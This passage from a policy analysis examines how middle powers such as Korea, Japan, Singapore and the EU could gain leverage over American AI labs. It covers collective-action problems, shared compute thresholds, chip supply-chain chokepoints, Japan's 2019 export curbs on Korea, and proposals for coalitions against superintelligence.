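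Customers who lose access to a model can also switch to another permanently. Anthropic says the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software faults that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. Daiwa Institute of Research concludes that restricting one supplier has little effect once other models have the same abilities. If a bank in Tokyo moves to a downloaded model after a shutdown, the US government has less leverage over it in the next dispute, and the lab has less reason to expect it to return.

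Labs therefore have good reason to lobby the US government for their foreign customers. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to partners abroad. A deployer state can make such lobbying more likely by being a large and trustworthy customer, though it will then hesitate to threaten the company that is lobbying for it.

The June order shut out American customers only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. That gave Americans reason to complain, which made them useful allies. If labs build quick and reliable nationality checks, the next order could leave American users unaffected, and it might then last much longer than the eighteen days the June order did.

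Because Anthropic has promised early testing, other governments can also ask for a summary of what the American testers found. The American government may refuse to let the company share findings about cyberattacks. Governments that ask Anthropic and the Commerce Department together would at least learn which of them is blocking the release.

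## Acting together and using the chip supply chain

A lab can refuse one ministry far more easily than a group of them. On the earlier estimates, Korea, Japan and Singapore together have about 7% of ChatGPT's users, and adding the EU raises that to about 22%. Suppose each of three markets brings a lab $200 million a year in profit. No single state could make the lab accept a change that costs $300 million, but the three together could if the lab thought there was more than a 50% chance that they would close their markets to it.

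A shared rule also costs the lab less to follow. If three countries each require their own reporting form, and each form costs $5 million a year, the lab spends $15 million a year. If they accept the same form, and sending it to each of the other two governments costs $500,000, the total falls to $6 million. Retaliation may be lighter for each member too, because the home state hurts more of its own importers when it punishes several trading partners at once.

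### Why each state prefers to let others act

Suppose three states want a lab to make its model harder to misuse, which would cost the lab $200 million a year. The change would apply everywhere, so each state would gain $40 million a year, even if it had not asked for the change. The lab earns $200 million a year in each state's market and thinks there is a 60% chance that states threatening to close their markets would do so. If one state makes the threat, the lab's expected loss is $120 million, which is less than the cost of the change. A second state joining would raise the expected loss to $240 million, giving the lab a financial reason to comply.

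Retaliation and lost investment cost the states that confront the lab a total of $60 million, which they split equally. A state that stays out while another confronts the lab gains $15 million in investment that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The table shows one state's yearly result in millions of dollars.

| Other states confronting the lab | If this state joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
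| None | −60 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 15 |
| Two | 20 | 55 |

Staying out pays better in every row, so all three states stay out and gain nothing, although each would gain $20 million if all three acted.

Mancur Olson described this kind of failure in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a group often fails to obtain a benefit that everybody would enjoy, unless it can compel or reward its members to contribute. An exception is a group with one member so large that it gains from acting even if no other member contributes. The EU is the nearest equivalent to such a member in AI, and smaller states can benefit from any improvement it obtains without contributing.

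The three states could sign an agreement that takes effect only when all of them have joined. Each would then choose between $20 million and nothing. They would also need a penalty of more than $35 million for leaving, because a member that left later would get $55 million instead of $20 million. Even with a $40 million penalty, the American government could get one state to leave by offering it slightly more than $5 million. A second state would want slightly more than $35 million, and the threat would fail once both had left.

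In *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance expects something similar if middle powers try to build an alternative to American and Chinese technology. Washington might see the project as a security challenge and offer individual states separate deals.

The example also assumes that the home state has a fixed amount of retaliation to divide. If each state had to bear the full $60 million, each would lose $20 million even when all three acted. This is a serious possibility, since the tariffs that the US Trade Representative proposed in November 2026 covered 14 economies at once. The EU prevents its members from defecting, because the AI Act binds all 27. Korea, Japan and Singapore have no common legislature or court that could bind them.

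### What international bodies ask of labs

Of the joint arrangements that existed in 2026, only the EU's imposes a directly enforceable duty on a lab. The others produce methods, reports and statements.

All three Asian states belong to the network of AI safety institutes that governments set up in November 2024 and later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the EU and the United States. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

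The network finished its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It advises independent testers, not labs, on choosing and running tests that software can grade. It leaves out the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk, which are those of safeguards, of AI agents and of how much a model helps a person carry out a dangerous task. The network may cover some of these later. Even with these gaps, a common method would make it easier for a small institute to rely on another's results.

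The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started as G7 chair in 2023, comes closer to setting expectations for developers. It has a code of conduct and a public reporting system run by the OECD. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, compared with 25 in 2025. Labs can decline to report, and the OECD cannot fine them for it. The 2026 questionnaire does make reports easier to compare, because several questions combine tick boxes with a written explanation.

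G7 digital ministers discussed frontier models again on 20 October 2026. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, reports that the chair's statement covered misuse, loss of control, and measures that developers could take before release. The ministers wanted a common approach to sharing information about incidents but planned to work with developers on a voluntary basis. They mentioned a high-level group as an option but did not create one. Korea attended only the session on protecting young people online, so it took no part in the discussion of AI security.

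Financial regulators can coordinate through the G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. The group said its September 2025 statement on AI and cybersecurity set no regulatory expectations. National supervisors can still turn such advice into questions for banks, and banks can put those questions to their AI suppliers. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued guides on AI governance in 2024 and 2025, which are also voluntary.

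The Council of Europe's AI convention binds the states that ratify it but lets them decide how to apply it to companies. Japan helped negotiate it, but Korea and Singapore did not.

### Agreeing on which models count

Governments cannot make a joint demand until they agree on which models it covers. The EU's compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations and Korea's is 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the heavier duties in the EU but not in Korea. If someone used the model to help attack hospitals in both places, the developer would have to report it to the EU's AI Office but could tell the Korean ministry that Korea's safety duty did not apply.

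Many models fall into this gap. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above the European threshold, most of them below the Korean one. The problem is worse elsewhere, because three-quarters of the binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues mapped do not define general-purpose AI.

The two governments could start where their laws overlap. Every model above Korea's threshold is also above the EU's, and California also uses Korea's higher figure. A joint request limited to models above 10²⁶ operations would not require a new threshold, though it would miss capable models trained with less compute. The governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. A shared form for incident reports, similar to Christoph's standard summary for evaluations, seems the most promising first project.

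### Who makes the parts

Several deployer states have a different source of leverage because they host factories that supply AI chips. American companies design most of these chips but depend on firms in Asia and Europe to make them.

| Part or service | Main suppliers | Approximate share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% of revenue |
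| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (Korea) | 80% of mid-year shipments |
| Photoresist, a light-sensitive coating | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and others (Japan) | 90% |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) | Half |

ASML's machines print the finest circuits on a chip. The company spent about €6 billion and 17 years developing them, so a competitor is unlikely to catch up within a few generations of AI models. TSMC uses the machines to make processors for Nvidia, Google and others. SK Hynix had about 62% of memory shipments in the second quarter of 2025, and Samsung's share grew later that year. Micron, the American supplier, had about a fifth of the market and could not quickly replace the other two.

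Singapore has chip factories of its own but no comparable hold over a part that AI processors need.

### Trading parts for access or safety

A lab that left the Korean market would still need memory chips, so control over chip supplies would give a state leverage that the lab could not escape by leaving. If OpenAI got 5% less computing than the $50 billion it plans for 2026, it would lose $2.5 billion worth, over twelve times the $200 million in the example.

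Chatham House suggests that states offer such specialities in return for the long-term access agreements it recommends. These offers are easier to sustain than threats. While memory is scarce, Korea could encourage SK Hynix to reserve supplies for a lab, and in return ask the lab for access during the next American cut-off and copies of incident reports. A demand to delay a frontier model would be much harder to present as an exchange.

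Brookings opposes using these supplies as pressure, arguing that it would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Leicht accepts that the leverage is real but calls using it "economically suicidal". Korea's export figures support him on a long embargo, since the country exported about $173 billion of semiconductors in 2025, roughly a quarter of all its exports. But holding back a tenth of its chip exports for one month would cost about $1.4 billion in sales. A shortage of ordinary memory would reduce the loss, since factories could switch some production to it, but the companies would still lose the trust of their best customers.

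Korea would also find it hard to target a single lab. SK Hynix sells mainly to chip designers such as Nvidia, whose processors go to cloud companies that rent them to labs, so an embargo would hurt labs that had complied along with the one that had not. To avoid this, Korea would need Nvidia and the cloud companies to track where the memory went, and they would have good reason to refuse.

The United States could respond strongly to such pressure because the same supply chain depends on American technology. The light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from its subsidiary in San Diego, and Korean memory factories use American equipment. The United States has already used this position against China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, recounts how it brought Japan and the Netherlands into its chip controls, though both still resist parts of them. If Korea tried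 to use a memory factory as leverage, an American order stopping the supply of components or maintenance could disable that factory.

Private ownership is a further obstacle, though a smaller one than it seems. SK Hynix answers to its shareholders, and the Korean government cannot simply tell it whom to supply. But governments can refuse export licences, as the Dutch government does for some ASML sales to China. Some also own stakes in suppliers. A Japanese state-backed fund, for example, bought JSR in 2024. However, a lab would know that the companies would lobby hard against an embargo.

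Many of the suppliers' governments have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling governments that membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The letter may never have been sent. Its immediate target was China's rival organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of suppliers that bargained with American labs.

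### Japan's export curbs on Korea

Japan used chip materials in this way in July 2019. Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work before and during the Second World War. Japan then required individual export licences for three materials sold to Korea: photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. It said the measure concerned security controls, but its ministers also complained of broken trust over the court cases.

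Korea looked very exposed because it bought more than 90% of its photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and about 44% of its hydrogen fluoride, from Japan. Samsung and SK Hynix searched for other suppliers, while the government funded domestic ones and complained to the World Trade Organization. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods, and Japan's beer exports to Korea fell to zero that October.

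The Korean government did not give way on the court rulings. Japan lifted the curbs in March 2023, after a new Korean president had announced that a Korean foundation would pay the victims. He wanted better relations with Japan for several reasons, including security, so the curbs were at most a small part of his decision. By the time Japan lifted them, Japanese producers had lost sales because Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen almost 90% from their 2018 level.

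The results differed by material. Korea still bought about three-quarters of its photoresist from Japan in 2022, because photoresist is much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride. These results partly support the Stanford memo's warning that a country may be able to use this leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. How long the leverage lasts depends on the product, and ASML's machines would be harder to replace than any of the three materials.

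The case is also a limited test because Japan kept granting licences and Korean chip factories never stopped. A complete cut-off would have hurt Korea far more, but it would also have done more harm to Japanese suppliers and to the companies waiting for Korean memory. Japan asked for a politically difficult concession and threatened a loss that Korea could reduce within a year or two. A state that demanded changes to a frontier model in exchange for memory would risk making the same mistake, and the United States could retaliate on a much larger scale.

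### Certificates, sanctions and defences

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, proposes a less confrontational role for states such as Korea, Singapore and India. She argues that because even developers cannot fully explain what their models do, trust has to come from audits, certificates and disclosure. This gives influence to whoever runs institutions that others trust. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims, so a capable state with ties to both could test systems and translate between their rules.

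Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs on trial evidence even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. But drug regulators can keep untested products off the market, which Singapore's voluntary certificates cannot do. Brokerage would also require labs to grant access and both great powers to accept the results. Her Korean case is mostly about chips. South Korea obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their factories in China, which shows skilful diplomacy but not influence over a lab. Tran presents the paper as an initial exploration and notes that it gives little attention to companies.

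Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that warn about AI risk, propose far stronger pressure in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. Middle powers would restrict exports of AI hardware and imports of AI services from non-members. If a country continued dangerous research, penalties would rise through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. All members would act at the same time so that retaliation fell on the whole group.

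The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. This makes it less risky for a country to join first. The EU, Japan and Korea together would meet the output threshold but have under 8% of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects the United States and China to lead, arguing that no AI agreement can work without them.

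Leicht calls the middle-power plan honest about how much pressure it would need, but says that it has no way out and offers "great rewards for defection". Whether a state should accept these drawbacks depends mainly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. If superintelligence could kill everybody, almost any loss of trade is worth accepting to prevent it. Few governments reason that way now. According to the Stanford memo, the main foreign reaction to the June suspension of Anthropic's models was fear of an American "kill switch" rather than of the models' dangerous capabilities.

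The memo discusses a bargain that starts from this fear, in which the United States would promise deployer states access to frontier models and they would make safety and security commitments in return. India or Brazil could offer data or energy, but according to the memo, states without such assets would probably have little to bargain with. Many governments also doubt that Washington would keep its word. A state that supplies something the Americans need could at least withhold it if they broke their promise.

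Leicht would put the effort into resilience instead, meaning defences against AI-enabled crime, terrorism and cyberattacks. A country that repairs its hospitals' software benefits even if no other country does the same, so this work largely avoids the problem in the three-state example. It cannot remove a dangerous capability from a model, and attackers may find new faults faster than hospitals can repair the old ones. Korea, Japan and Singapore could reduce the work for each country by sharing the faults they find, and they would not need any lab's consent to do so.
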